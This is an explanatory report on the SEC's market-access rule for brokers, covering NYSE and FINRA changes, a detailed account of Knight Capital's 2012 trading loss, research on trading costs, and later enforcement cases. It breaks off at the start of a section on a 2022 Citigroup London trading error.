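Floor brokers, who handle orders on the NYSE's trading floor, sometimes trade under another member's identifier. In March 2025 the NYSE stopped letting them set pre-trade controls or use the kill switch for those orders, according to PRIA's *NYSE Speeds Up Brokers' Safety Nets on the Floor* (2025), a summary from a service that tracks federal notices.

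The NYSE filed a new amendment on February 19, 2026, which the SEC (2026) published a week later. PRIA's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026) reports that the amendment gave floor brokers back the kill switch and all but three of the controls. Those three apply to single orders in particular stocks and include limits on short sales. The NYSE planned to put the change into effect by the end of June 2026.

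A floor broker who notices a faulty program can stop it faster with a kill switch than by calling the member whose identifier is on the orders. But if each firm assumes the other is watching, neither may act. The market-access rule still holds the firm with the identifier responsible for its own controls.

### FINRA, and the rule's renewal in 2025

FINRA's supervision rules apply alongside the SEC's. FINRA told the SEC in 2010 that its members already had to monitor and supervise every order they were responsible for, including orders that customers sent through them. It also thought a broker trading through another broker should have the same duties as if it had sent the orders itself. A broker may therefore have to answer to FINRA for an order even when another firm ran the pre-trade checks.

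Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, the SEC also needs regular approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, to keep requiring the rule's paperwork. In September 2025 the SEC asked it to extend its approval for Rule 15c3-5. The request updated the estimates of the work involved, which PRIA's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025) summarizes, but did not change what brokers have to do.

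| SEC estimate | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers that must comply | 1,375 | 500 |
| Staff hours per broker each year | 175 | 160 |
| Hardware and software per broker each year | $20,500 | $20,500 |
| Total cost per broker each year | about $82,100 | about $92,200 |
| Total cost for all brokers each year | $112.9 million | about $46 million |

The hardware and software figure is the same after 15 years, which suggests that the SEC carried it forward instead of measuring it again. The total is lower because the number of brokers fell by almost two-thirds. In 2010 some firms had predicted that the rule would drive small brokers away, while others expected trading firms to register as brokers to avoid the latency of someone else's checks. The SEC had guessed the two effects might cancel out. The lower count fits the first prediction, but brokers could also have merged or left for other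 reasons, and the SEC may have counted them differently.

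## What went wrong at Knight Capital, and why did the rule not prevent it?

On August 1, 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's order router made the firm trade nearly 400 million shares, almost none of which customers had ordered. For eight months, the market-access rule had required brokers to limit their total exposure, but Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block an order. The fullest public account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

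Knight was a large and experienced firm. It handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US stocks, for itself and for customers that included Fidelity, TD Ameritrade and Vanguard. Six weeks before the accident, its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told a House subcommittee that Knight made about 4 million trades on a typical day and that its data centers were among the most reliable in the industry (*Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*, 2012). He also listed the rules on sponsored access among what he called the SEC's careful, measured responses to the market plunge of May 2010.

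### A function that Knight had retired

Knight's router, SMARS, had an older function called Power Peg. It sent out child orders while a counter added up the shares that had traded, and it stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. The fault developed in four steps over nine years.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on the router's servers, where an incoming order could still activate it.
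2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, because another application needed it. Nobody retested Power Peg, which no longer had any way to tell when a parent order was complete.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for the NYSE's Retail Liquidity Program, which offered individual investors slightly better prices and would open on August 1. Orders for the program carried a flag, a field that a program can set to "yes" or "no". Knight reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, and planned to delete Power Peg so that "yes" would activate only the new code.
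4. On July 27 Knight began copying the new code to the router's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one. Knight did not have a second technician check the work, and it had no written procedure that required a check, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code.

Reusing the flag made the missed server dangerous. If Knight had used a new flag, the eighth server would probably have ignored or rejected the orders, because its old code had no instruction for that flag. Instead, setting the flag to "yes" activated the new program on seven servers and, on the eighth, a broken function that Knight had retired nine years earlier.

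*The Knight Capital Disaster*, which its writer describes as a second- or third-hand account, offers reasons for these choices. It states that the router's order format had no room for another flag, and that the technician used a script that skipped a server under maintenance and then reported success. If so, the technician had reason to think the job was complete. But the account differs from the SEC's on basic facts, such as the number of servers, which it gives as ten, so its details should be treated with caution.

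### One order on the eighth server

Suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares and the router buys 100 at a time. The sizes are invented, but the steps follow the SEC's findings.

1. The parent order arrives with its flag set to "yes". On any of the seven updated servers, the new code would buy 300 shares and stop.
2. On the eighth server, the flag activates Power Peg, which sends a child order for 100 shares. The order trades.
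3. Two more child orders trade, so the customer has all 300 shares. Another part of Knight's system records the parent as complete, but this information never reaches the router.
4. Power Peg has no working counter, so it sends a fourth child order, then a fifth, and keeps going.
5. Knight's systems can't match the extra shares to what any customer still needs. They put them in a holding account called the 33 Account, and Knight owns them.

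A parent order to sell went wrong in the same way, except that Knight sold shares it did not have. On average, each of the 212 parent orders that reached Power Peg led to almost 19,000 trades totaling 1.9 million shares.

### The morning of August 1

At 8:01 a.m. one of Knight's internal systems began sending a group of staff automatic e-mails that referred to the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails concerned a separate batch of orders for trading before the open, but the errors had the same cause as the later losses, so anyone who followed one up could have found the missed server in time. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

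After the open, the eighth server began to trade. PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring screen, showed senior staff a large position building up in the 33 Account. PMON displayed positions only after trades had happened and could not block an order. It sent no alerts and did not display limits, so the person watching had to know that the 33 Account's limit was $2 million. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and some of its reports that morning were inaccurate.

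The staff could not quickly tell where the position came from, because the 33 Account held shares from several sources. They could not have identified the source from the number of trades either, because Knight made about 4 million trades on a normal day. Those trades were normally spread across roughly 19,000 securities over six and a half hours, but this time Knight made about as many in 45 minutes, in 154 stocks.

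Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is a normal response to a new fault. This made the problem worse because the old code on those servers included Power Peg. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag set to "yes", so all eight servers could now malfunction in the same way.

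At some point that morning Knight also asked its market-making clients to send their orders in listed stocks elsewhere, according to a company statement in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. That would have reduced new parent orders, but each one already in Power Peg kept producing child orders, and only disconnecting the router would have stopped them. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a faulty system, and the orders continued for about 45 minutes.

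### What 45 minutes cost

Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, which gives these average rates:

| | Total | Per second |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | over 4 million | about 1,500 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | about 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | about $2.5 million |
| Loss | over $460 million | about $170,000 |

Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 stocks, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Together, these positions were more than 3,300 times the 33 Account's limit. In its 2010 example of a faulty program, the SEC assumed that the program would send 1,000 orders a second and that somebody would stop it after two minutes. Knight's router sent orders faster than that and ran more than 20 times as long.

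The loss was about 7 percent of the value of the positions, and part of it came from Knight's own effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10 percent. *Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) studies a glitch at a high-frequency market maker that closely matches this one. Stocks the firm bought heavily rose by about 4 percent during the glitch, stocks it sold heavily fell by about as much, and prices took a day to return. Knight was therefore buying at prices that its own orders had raised. When it sold the shares, its buying no longer held prices up, and selling billions of dollars of stock quickly would have added to the loss.

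Investors who took the other side of Knight's trades got better prices than usual, while those who traded in the same direction got worse ones. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that large institutions' costs of trading the affected stocks stayed higher for over a week, long after the bid-ask spread had returned to normal.

Published figures for the loss differ because Knight revised them. Popper (2012) reported the firm's first figure, $440 million, the day after the loss. Knight Capital's 2012 annual report (*Form 10-K*) gives a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $468.1 million including related legal and professional costs. The trading loss was almost two and a half times the firm's pre-tax profit for 2011.

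### The checks that Knight lacked

Knight's customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally all had controls to catch errors before orders reached the router. The 212 parent orders were genuine and passed these controls. The mistakes began inside the router, and Knight had few checks between the router and the exchanges.

The router had a price cap that stopped a parent order and its child orders from trading at a price more than 9.5 percent worse than the best price in the market when the parent arrived. But the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the open to take part in the opening auction, and the SEC counted the 212 parent orders among these. A price cap was also the wrong control for this error, because the problem with most of the child orders was their number, not their price.

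The SEC matched the failures to the rule as follows:

| Paragraph | What the rule requires | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| (c)(1)(i) | Block orders that would exceed a preset limit on exposure | No firm-wide limit could block an order. Some trading groups had position limits, but these ignored open orders. |
| (c)(1)(ii) | Block erroneous and duplicate orders | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. |
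| (b) | Maintain and document a reasonably designed system of controls | Knight had no written procedures for installing the router's code, retesting old code or responding to an incident. Its description of its controls was incomplete. |
| (e)(1) | Review the controls regularly | The reviews did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. |
| (e)(2) | Have the chief executive certify that the controls comply | He certified something else. |

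Knight also broke two rules on short selling because the router marked short sales as ordinary sales and nobody had arranged to borrow the shares.

A second technician could have prevented the accident before August 1, as could a test of Power Peg in 2005, but either would have caught only this fault. A check at the router's exit would have caught any error that sent out more shares than customers had ordered. In the 300-share example, it would have blocked the fourth child order a fraction of a second after the open, and Knight would have lost nothing. The check would have needed its own count, because the router's counter had failed.

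Knight most needed an automatic limit on exposure, because such a limit works regardless of what caused the orders. The next table assumes that the positions grew at a steady pace and that Knight lost 7 percent of their value.

| Limit on unwanted positions | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (the 33 Account's limit) | less than 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
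| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| No automatic limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The true times were probably longer for the smaller limits, because the fault spread to more servers as the morning went on. The losses might have been smaller than the table suggests, since small positions move prices less. The two larger limits are invented. The rule requires a firm-wide limit, and a market maker of Knight's size would have needed a fairly high one for ordinary trading. Even so, a $500 million limit would have prevented more than 90 percent of the loss.

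Knight knew how to build this kind of control, since one of its trading groups ran strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The firm had no such control for the 33 Account, perhaps because the account held leftover positions rather than a strategy that anyone had chosen to run.

### How Knight judged itself compliant

Knight began to assess its controls before the first compliance deadline, July 14, 2011. Its compliance department met with the business and technology units, and the group concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, a method that could not reveal that a control was missing at the router. They also did not consider that PMON, a screen for watching positions, could not stop an order.

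Knight also struggled to describe its controls accurately in writing. The first full draft, in September 2011, left out its Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders. The next draft, in January 2012, left out the desk that acted as lead market maker in some securities. Knight added that desk in July 2012, a year after the deadline and weeks before the accident. The staff reviewing the controls had to spend much of their time correcting the description, and they disagreed about whether some reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

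An earlier accident should have prompted a wider review. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster rehearsal. On Monday morning the lead market-making desk was still using the data to set its prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by limiting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a line about test data to a checklist. These were sensible repairs to one system, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also flood the market with bad orders. It also left the lead market-making desk out of the written description for another nine months.

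In March 2012 Joyce signed the annual certification, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The rule requires the chief executive to certify that the controls themselves comply. The SEC treated the wording as a violation but accepted that it was an unintentional drafting error. Joyce and eight senior employees who had signed similar statements to him believed they were certifying compliance, so correct wording would probably have changed nothing.

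The rule failed at Knight because the firm had not complied with it, and only the firm's own staff had checked. The SEC had published no formal guidance on the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Each broker judged for itself whether its system was "reasonably designed", and a firm could be wrong about this for a year before an accident revealed it.

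The requirement to stop orders above a preset limit was clear enough in 2010, but some of Knight's other failures were less obviously violations. The rule does not mention installing software or retesting old code, and the SEC derived both duties from the general standard in paragraph (b). WilmerHale pointed out that these findings resembled Regulation SCI, a separate proposal on the reliability of trading systems. The SEC had published that proposal only in March 2013, and it would not cover every broker.

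### Why most of the trades stood

Knight could have avoided most of its loss if the exchanges had cancelled the trades, but the NYSE cancelled some trades in only six stocks. One was Wizzard Software, which rose to $14.76 after closing the previous day at $3.50, according to Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*. The exchange cancelled only the Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, so sales to Knight at $4.60, for example, stood.

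After the market plunge of May 2010, exchanges gave up much of their freedom to decide which mistaken trades to cancel, under amendments the SEC approved that September. A notice in the Federal Register (2012) describes the amendments as setting clearer standards and curtailing discretion. Under the new standards, a trade in a stock priced at $25 or less could be canceled only if its price was at least 10 percent beyond the price that triggered a trading halt. Most of Knight's trades did not qualify because prices had moved too little.

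Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended letting the trades stand. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports her view that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes. Cancelling the trades would have shifted losses to people who had done nothing wrong. For example, an investor who had sold shares to Knight and then bought something else with the money would have owned both. Letting the trades stand also gave other firms a strong reason to check their systems.

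### The rescue and the merger

Knight Capital (2012) said that the loss had depleted its capital and caused customers and trading partners to lose confidence, creating a liquidity crisis that threatened its ability to operate. On August 6, five days after the accident, a group of firms led by the investment bank Jefferies paid $400 million for preferred shares in Knight, which kept $359.5 million after fees and costs.

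The investors could convert their preferred shares into about 267 million ordinary shares, at $1.50 each. Knight had 99 million shares outstanding in February, according to its *Form 10-K Annual Report* (2012), so full conversion would have given the investors almost three-quarters of the company. Knight also agreed to add three directors to its board.

Customers returned faster than the firm's finances recovered. By the end of September, the volume of client orders Knight executed electronically was close to its level before the accident. On December 19 Knight agreed to merge with Getco, the high-frequency market maker, and they became KCG Holdings on July 1, 2013.

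### The penalty

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6 percent of its trading loss. The penalty added little deterrent for a firm that had already nearly failed. It may have mattered more to brokers that had equally weak controls but better luck, because it showed that the SEC would enforce the rule.

The Knight case was the SEC's first under the market-access rule, but exchanges had already brought cases under it. WilmerHale cites Nasdaq's December 2011 settlement with Jefferies, which later led Knight's rescue, and the Chicago Board Options Exchange's September 2012 settlement with Woodmere Trading.

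The SEC also censured Knight and found that its violations were "willful". In securities law this means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

The outside review may have been the more useful part of the settlement. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it developed software, installed code, limited the whole firm's exposure and responded to incidents. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but had to accept the original recommendations if the two could not agree. The consultant had to certify that the controls were reasonably designed and report again within 180 days on how they were working. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without SEC staff approval, and the consultant could not take other work from Knight for two years afterwards. These terms addressed the weakness in Knight's earlier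 reviews, which its own employees had carried out.

### Did the speed race cause it?

One reason to blame the speed race is the design of Knight's order router, SMARS. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that Knight built SMARS to be fast and left most risk checks to the servers upstream. If that is right, Knight sped up the router by leaving out the check that would have saved the firm. The same pressure led some brokers to drop checks on their customers' orders.

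Speed was a poor reason to leave out the check. Joyce told Congress that Knight measured its response times in milliseconds. In 2010 Lime Brokerage was advertising a full set of checks that took less than 10 microseconds, which is less than 1 percent of a millisecond. The orders that caused the loss came through brokers from individual investors, who were not racing rivals to trade on stale quotes.

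Knight's accident did not require extreme speed. Its 4 million mistaken trades in 45 minutes came to about 1,500 a second, or about ten a second in each of 154 stocks. Ordinary automated systems could trade at that rate long before traders competed over microseconds. Automation made the loss possible, because no person could have placed that many trades in that time, but lower costs would probably have brought most of that automation even without the speed race.

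Competition for retail customers is a more plausible explanation for Knight's haste. The NYSE had designed its new program partly to win back trading from firms such as Knight, and Knight had warned investors in its annual report that it could lose market share to the program. The SEC approved the program on July 3, 2012, and it opened 29 days later. Knight began installing its code three trading days before the opening.

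*In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reported that some market experts blamed the exchanges and the SEC for the pace of rule changes. The NYSE had already changed its trading rules 35 times that year and Nasdaq 93 times, and each change could force trading firms to revise their software. A decade earlier, the NYSE had typically made about 30 changes a year. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, added that exchanges usually test a new system on a few stocks before extending it to all of them.

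NYSE officials replied that they had published the details the previous October, that Knight had tested the system successfully earlier in the year, and that they had told firms to use it for only a few stocks at first. Knight's rivals faced the same deadline and do not appear to have had similar trouble. The deadline probably encouraged haste, but the SEC did not find that anyone at Knight skipped a step to meet it. Two of the mistakes were made in 2003 and 2005, when there was no deadline.

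*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, written by an engineer for Kitchen Soap (2013), argues that the SEC's findings cannot settle what caused the accident. The SEC's task was to compare Knight's conduct with the rule, and it did not try to explain why each decision had seemed reasonable to the people who made it, what other work they were doing or how they diagnosed the fault. The importance of the 97 e-mails is obvious in hindsight, but staff who receive many harmless error messages learn to ignore them. The article also asks whether Knight's precautions would have looked so careless if the firm had lost only $1,000. Aviation has a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, that investigates accidents without enforcing rules, but electronic trading had no equivalent.

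This objection is strong for the missed server, the old code and the e-mails, where the SEC relied on what a better procedure "could have" prevented. Many firms probably had similar habits and never suffered for them. The objection is much weaker for the exposure limit, because the SEC wrote that requirement in 2010, before Knight's failure. Not having a limit would have broken the rule even if nothing had gone wrong on August 1.

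Software mistakes are also to be expected, even when nobody can predict a particular one. In Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012), Ed Schlesinger, who headed electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that trading software could be in as many as 10 to the 100th power different states, far more than anyone could test. A firm therefore needs a limit that works even when the program is wrong. Poor software practice led Knight to send the bad orders, which nearly destroyed the firm because it had no such limit.

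Competition may still have affected how much Knight spent on preventing such mistakes, because customers can see fast, cheap trades but not a control that has never been needed. The saving was small compared with the risk. Wedbush had told the SEC that suitable systems would cost more than $2 million a year, and Knight's router lost $2 million in about 12 seconds.

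## Have the pre-trade checks worked, and what did they cost?

The SEC wanted pre-trade checks to prevent accidents like Knight's, but the most careful research on them measures their effect on the cost of trading. Exchanges record every quote and trade, so economists can compare costs in the months before and after a compliance deadline. Accident prevention is harder to measure because accidents are rare and brokers seldom publish the bad orders they catch.

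### Cheaper trading after November 2011

Brokers had to start enforcing limits on total exposure on November 30, 2011, the last of the rule's deadlines. In *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (2021), Chakrabarty, Jain, Shkilko and colleagues compared trading in the two months before that date with the two months after. They concluded that the new check added latency, pushed some latency-sensitive strategies out of the market and made trading cheaper for investors.

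They studied 40 large, 40 medium-sized and 40 small US stocks over 80 trading days. The *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”* gives the equation that they fitted to each measure of trading:

measure = stock's usual level + trend + β × POST + controls + error

- POST is 0 before the deadline and 1 after it, so β is the change that followed the deadline.
- The trend allows for a steady drift over the four months.
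- The controls allow for changes in the stock's price, volatility and trading volume.

Like the economists who studied the NYSE's autoquote, they separated what market makers lose to price moves from what market makers keep. Their main results, in basis points, were:

| Measure | Average in the sample | Change after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's cost of trading (effective spread) | 6.7 | −0.4 |
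| Market maker's loss to price moves within 1 second | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Market maker's loss to price moves within 15 seconds | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| What the market maker keeps after 15 seconds | 2.3 | No significant change |

Trading costs fell by about 6 percent of their average. The researchers also estimated the saving in cents, at 0.22 cents a share, or $110 on the pension fund's 50,000 shares. Small stocks gained more than large ones (0.5 basis points against 0.2). Market makers kept about as much per trade as before, so the researchers concluded that competition had passed the whole saving on to investors.

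The timing of orders on Nasdaq supports this explanation. The share of trades that hit a new quote 100 to 200 microseconds after its owner posted it fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took longer than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. Market makers also became quicker to correct old prices. The share of quote changes and cancellations on Nasdaq that came within three milliseconds after a trade in the same stock on another exchange rose by about 1.1 points.

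These shifts are small, but a small delay can decide a race. The exposure limit also affects the two sides differently. A sniper sends a new order, which the broker must add to the customer's total and check against the limit. A market maker trying to escape the sniper sends a cancellation, which can only reduce exposure, so the broker has no reason to delay it.

The number of quotes fell by about 24 percent and the number of trades by about 15 percent, which also suggests that some fast strategies stopped. More shares waited at the best prices, though the increase was clear only in large stocks.

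### Could something else have narrowed spreads?

Markets also became calmer after the deadline, and spreads are usually narrower in calm markets. The researchers adjusted for each stock's volatility and, in another version, for the VIX, an index of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move. The saving of 0.4 basis points remained after both adjustments. They also ran the same calculation on market makers' losses around November 30, 2012, when no part of the rule changed, and found no significant effect, so the end of the year is an unlikely explanation.

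They then matched the 80 medium-sized and small US stocks with 80 Canadian stocks of similar value that traded only in Canada. Relative to the Canadian stocks, quotes in the US stocks fell by about 27 percent and trades by about 16 percent, and spreads narrowed. The spread result is weaker than the other two because the researchers had only daily data for Canada and had to estimate spreads roughly from each day's highest and lowest prices.

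The timing is harder to explain. Most of the rule had applied since July 14, 2011, including the checks on single orders and the requirement that brokers control them directly, so unfiltered access should have ended then. But market makers' losses to price moves did not fall around that date, whether measured over four months of trading or about 20 days. They did not fall in April 2014 either, when the SEC published answers to frequently asked questions about the rule.

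The exposure limit may have been slower to apply. A price check uses one order, while an exposure check needs a running total that changes with every order and trade. Some brokers may also have waited until the final deadline to switch on the whole system. Because quote and trade records do not show when each broker did this, the study is good evidence about the November deadline but weaker evidence about the ban on unfiltered access.

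The size of the effect is plausible but on the high side. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that all sniping in London cost investors 0.53 basis points, while the exposure check saved about 0.4 basis points by slowing only some traders. But the US sample weighted small and large stocks equally, and its average spread was about twice as wide. The saving of 0.2 basis points in large stocks is the better comparison.

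### An earlier explanation

The research began as a working paper that blamed heavy quoting. Themis Trading, a brokerage that welcomed the result, quoted the paper's main estimates in a 2013 post, *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality*. After the deadline, quoted spreads fell by 12.5 percent, effective spreads fell by 9.6 percent, and the number of shares at the best prices rose by 41 percent.

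The deadline reduced quoting, and the working paper used it as an instrument, an outside event that changes one thing and so reveals its effect on another. The paper estimated that a 1 percent drop in quoting relative to trading narrowed quoted spreads by 0.40 percent and effective spreads by 0.20 percent.

This method works only if the deadline affected spreads through quoting alone. If the exposure check also slowed snipers, as the published version argues, the working paper attributed savings from slower snipers to the drop in quoting. The published explanation is more convincing because the researchers observed the change in reaction times. It also gives less support to Themis's conclusion that heavy quoting and cancelling harm markets, because market makers cancel quotes partly to avoid being sniped.

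### Did the rule create two speeds?

At a conference in New York, Adam Afshar had predicted that brokers would trade fast and their customers more slowly, and Markets Media reported his warning that this could cause "significant damage". The study partly supports his prediction about speed, because some fast strategies disappeared after the deadline, but not his warning of damage, because trading became cheaper. The data do not identify traders, so the study could not show whether brokers' own trading desks took over from the customers who left.

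The effect may also have faded as faster checks let snipers recover some of the time they had lost. The study ends two months after the deadline, and technology companies had good reason to sell faster checks. Simon Garland of Kx Systems, a database company, said in the same article that compliance was all about risk management. His company offered a database that could store and process data in one place to reduce delay.

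Even so, the saving looks large beside the cost of the checks, which the SEC estimated at $112.9 million a year. At 0.22 cents a share, investors would save that much after trading about 51 billion shares, which took less than two weeks at the US market's volume then of roughly 7 billion a day. If each of the 1,375 brokers spent the $2 million a year that Wedbush had quoted, the total would be $2.75 billion, and investors would need about nine months of trading to save that much.

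These sums are based on the assumptions that 120 stocks represent the whole market and that the saving lasted. Much of the saving was money that fast traders would otherwise have earned. Society as a whole gained only if investors traded more as a result or firms spent less on speed, and the study did not measure either effect.

### Limits too high to block anything

Lower spreads were a side effect, since the rule's purpose was to stop bad orders. The SEC and the self-regulatory bodies have punished many brokers whose checks could not do that. These are some of the cases after Knight:

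| Settlement | Firm | What failed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Wedbush | Customers used trading platforms that Wedbush did not control | $2.44 million |
| December 2014 | Morgan Stanley | Staff raised a customer's limit twice without adequate inquiry | $4 million |
| June 2015 | Goldman Sachs | Price checks were too loose, and an employee lifted automatic blocks | $7 million |
| September 2015 | Latour Trading | The firm sent millions of orders that broke SEC rules | $5 million, plus over $3 million in profits, rebates and interest |
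| September 2016 | Merrill Lynch | Limits were far above normal trading | $12.5 million |
| After September 2023 | Unnamed broker (Nasdaq Texas) | Limits were too loose, and the firm had not made promised repairs | $85,000 |
| December 2024 or later | SogoTrade (FINRA) | Error controls were weak, and the firm skipped annual reviews | $75,000 |

Merrill Lynch is the clearest example of a firm that set a limit too high to be effective. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days of trading, in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Some other strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

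Merrill's orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Shares of the oil company Anadarko Petroleum and the software company Qualys each fell 99 percent and recovered within seconds. Merrill's parent company paid $15.5 million, including fines from other regulators and exchanges, according to Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016).

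The same fault appears in much later cases. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a broker that set its volume limit at 500 percent of a stock's average daily trading. That would have allowed an order for 395,000 shares of the stock that Merrill's limit failed to protect. The broker later cut the limit to 30 percent, or 23,700 shares of the same stock. For stocks above $50, its price check also allowed orders up to 5 percent from the market price, although the exchange would consider cancelling trades as errors at 3 percent. The firm gave no reason for the gap.

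The broker's predecessor had settled with four self-regulatory bodies in September 2023 over the same volume limit and the same failure to review overrides. It told them it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but it did not fix them. An $85,000 fine is about what the SEC estimated one broker would spend complying with the rule in a year, which makes repeated neglect fairly cheap for a large firm.

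Brokers have an incentive to set limits too high. Tight limits reject some genuine orders every day, and the customers who sent them complain, while loose limits cause the broker no trouble until a program fails, and then other people may bear part of the loss. The rule stopped brokers from competing over whether to check orders, but they could still compete over how strict the checks were, much as Woodbine had predicted in 2010.

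Regulators have responded by asking brokers to justify their limits before an accident happens. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls* describes a broker that had several layers of checks but no record of why it had chosen its limits. FINRA decided that some of the limits appeared too high to be effective, and fined the firm $84,375 as part of a $675,000 settlement with several regulators.

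### Blocks that people removed

A well-chosen limit also fails if someone can raise it without a good reason. On October 25, 2012, a trader at a small broker, Rochdale Securities, sent Morgan Stanley orders for about $525 million of Apple shares. Rochdale's daily limit there was $200 million. Morgan Stanley's desk raised the limit to $500 million and then to $750 million, and the SEC (2014) found that the desk did not inquire adequately before either increase.

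The pre-trade control had worked as the SEC intended, but people overruled it, and the orders turned out to be a fraud. A customer wanted 1,625 shares, and the trader had deliberately asked for 1,625,000. He planned to keep the profit if the price rose and to claim a typing mistake if it fell. The price fell, and Rochdale lost $5.3 million on the shares, which left it without enough capital to trade. The firm closed the following year.

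At Goldman Sachs, an employee overrode a check during a software failure. On August 20, 2013, a configuration error turned conditional options orders into live ones and gave them all a price of $1. The firm sent about 16,000 of these orders in less than an hour before the market opened, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman's price checks were much looser before the opening than during the day. Goldman's system automatically blocked outgoing orders when there were too many, but the employee lifted several of these blocks, and staff did not fully understand the firm's policy on them.

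Goldman lost $38 million, and The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the firm could have lost $500 million if the options exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades. By contrast, most of Knight's trades a year earlier were allowed to stand.

The SEC also found a weakness that had played no part in the accident. More than a year after Knight's failure, Goldman, a much larger firm, still lacked an effective capital limit, the control Knight had needed most. Goldman calculated how much of its capital it was using only every 30 minutes, left several business units out of the calculation for months, and had no way to shut off orders automatically at the limit. At the average pace of Knight's accident, a firm would build up about $4.4 billion of unwanted positions in 30 minutes.

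### Rules that customers and fast firms broke

In 2009 Wedbush had defended letting customers run their own checks, which the rule later banned. The SEC charged in June 2014 that Wedbush's customers still traded through platforms that the firm did not directly and exclusively control. The SEC said some of Wedbush's customers were firms with thousands of essentially anonymous overseas traders. One Wedbush official knew what the rule required, and another had received questions from exchanges about possible violations but did too little about them. In the settlement that November, Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and agreed to hire an independent consultant.

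So something close to unfiltered access survived the ban, at least for a while, and the exchanges had noticed signs of it. Wedbush's case also shows why the July 2011 deadline can't be taken as the day when every customer's order began to pass through its broker's checks.

The SEC's *Latour Trading Charged With Market Structure Rule Violations* (2015) reported that Latour, a high-frequency firm that traded its own money, had broken the market-access rule and other trading rules for nearly four years. Latour used intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader take one exchange's price immediately if the trader also sends orders to any exchange with a better price. The SEC counted about 12.6 million such orders, for more than 4.6 billion shares, that did not meet the conditions. These orders caused no sudden crash, so a limit on exposure would not have caught them. The case shows that a faulty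 regulatory check can run for years if the firm keeps making money.

Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put the fines from the rule's first decade at about $80 million. The SEC's five penalties in the table and Knight's $12 million add up to about $43 million, a little over half of that. They call the decade regulation by enforcement, in which firms had to work out the standard from a patchwork of guidance and other firms' settlements. That criticism is fair for volume limits, because the rule doesn't set a number. It is weaker for the annual review, which the rule has always clearly required. SogoTrade failed to carry out that review from January 2018 to December 2024, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines SogoTrade for alleged rule violations*.

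All of these accidents involved a check that was missing, too loose or switched off. This doesn't prove that good checks work, because regulators bring cases against brokers with bad ones. A broker whose sensible controls still let a bad order through would have complied with the rule and would not appear in the table.

### A London trade of $444 billion

The European law MiFID II similarly requires firms that offer electronic market access to keep customers within preset trading and credit limits. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business made a mistake large enough to test several kinds of control at once. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, described the trade when they fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in May 2024.

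The trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,000.

| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
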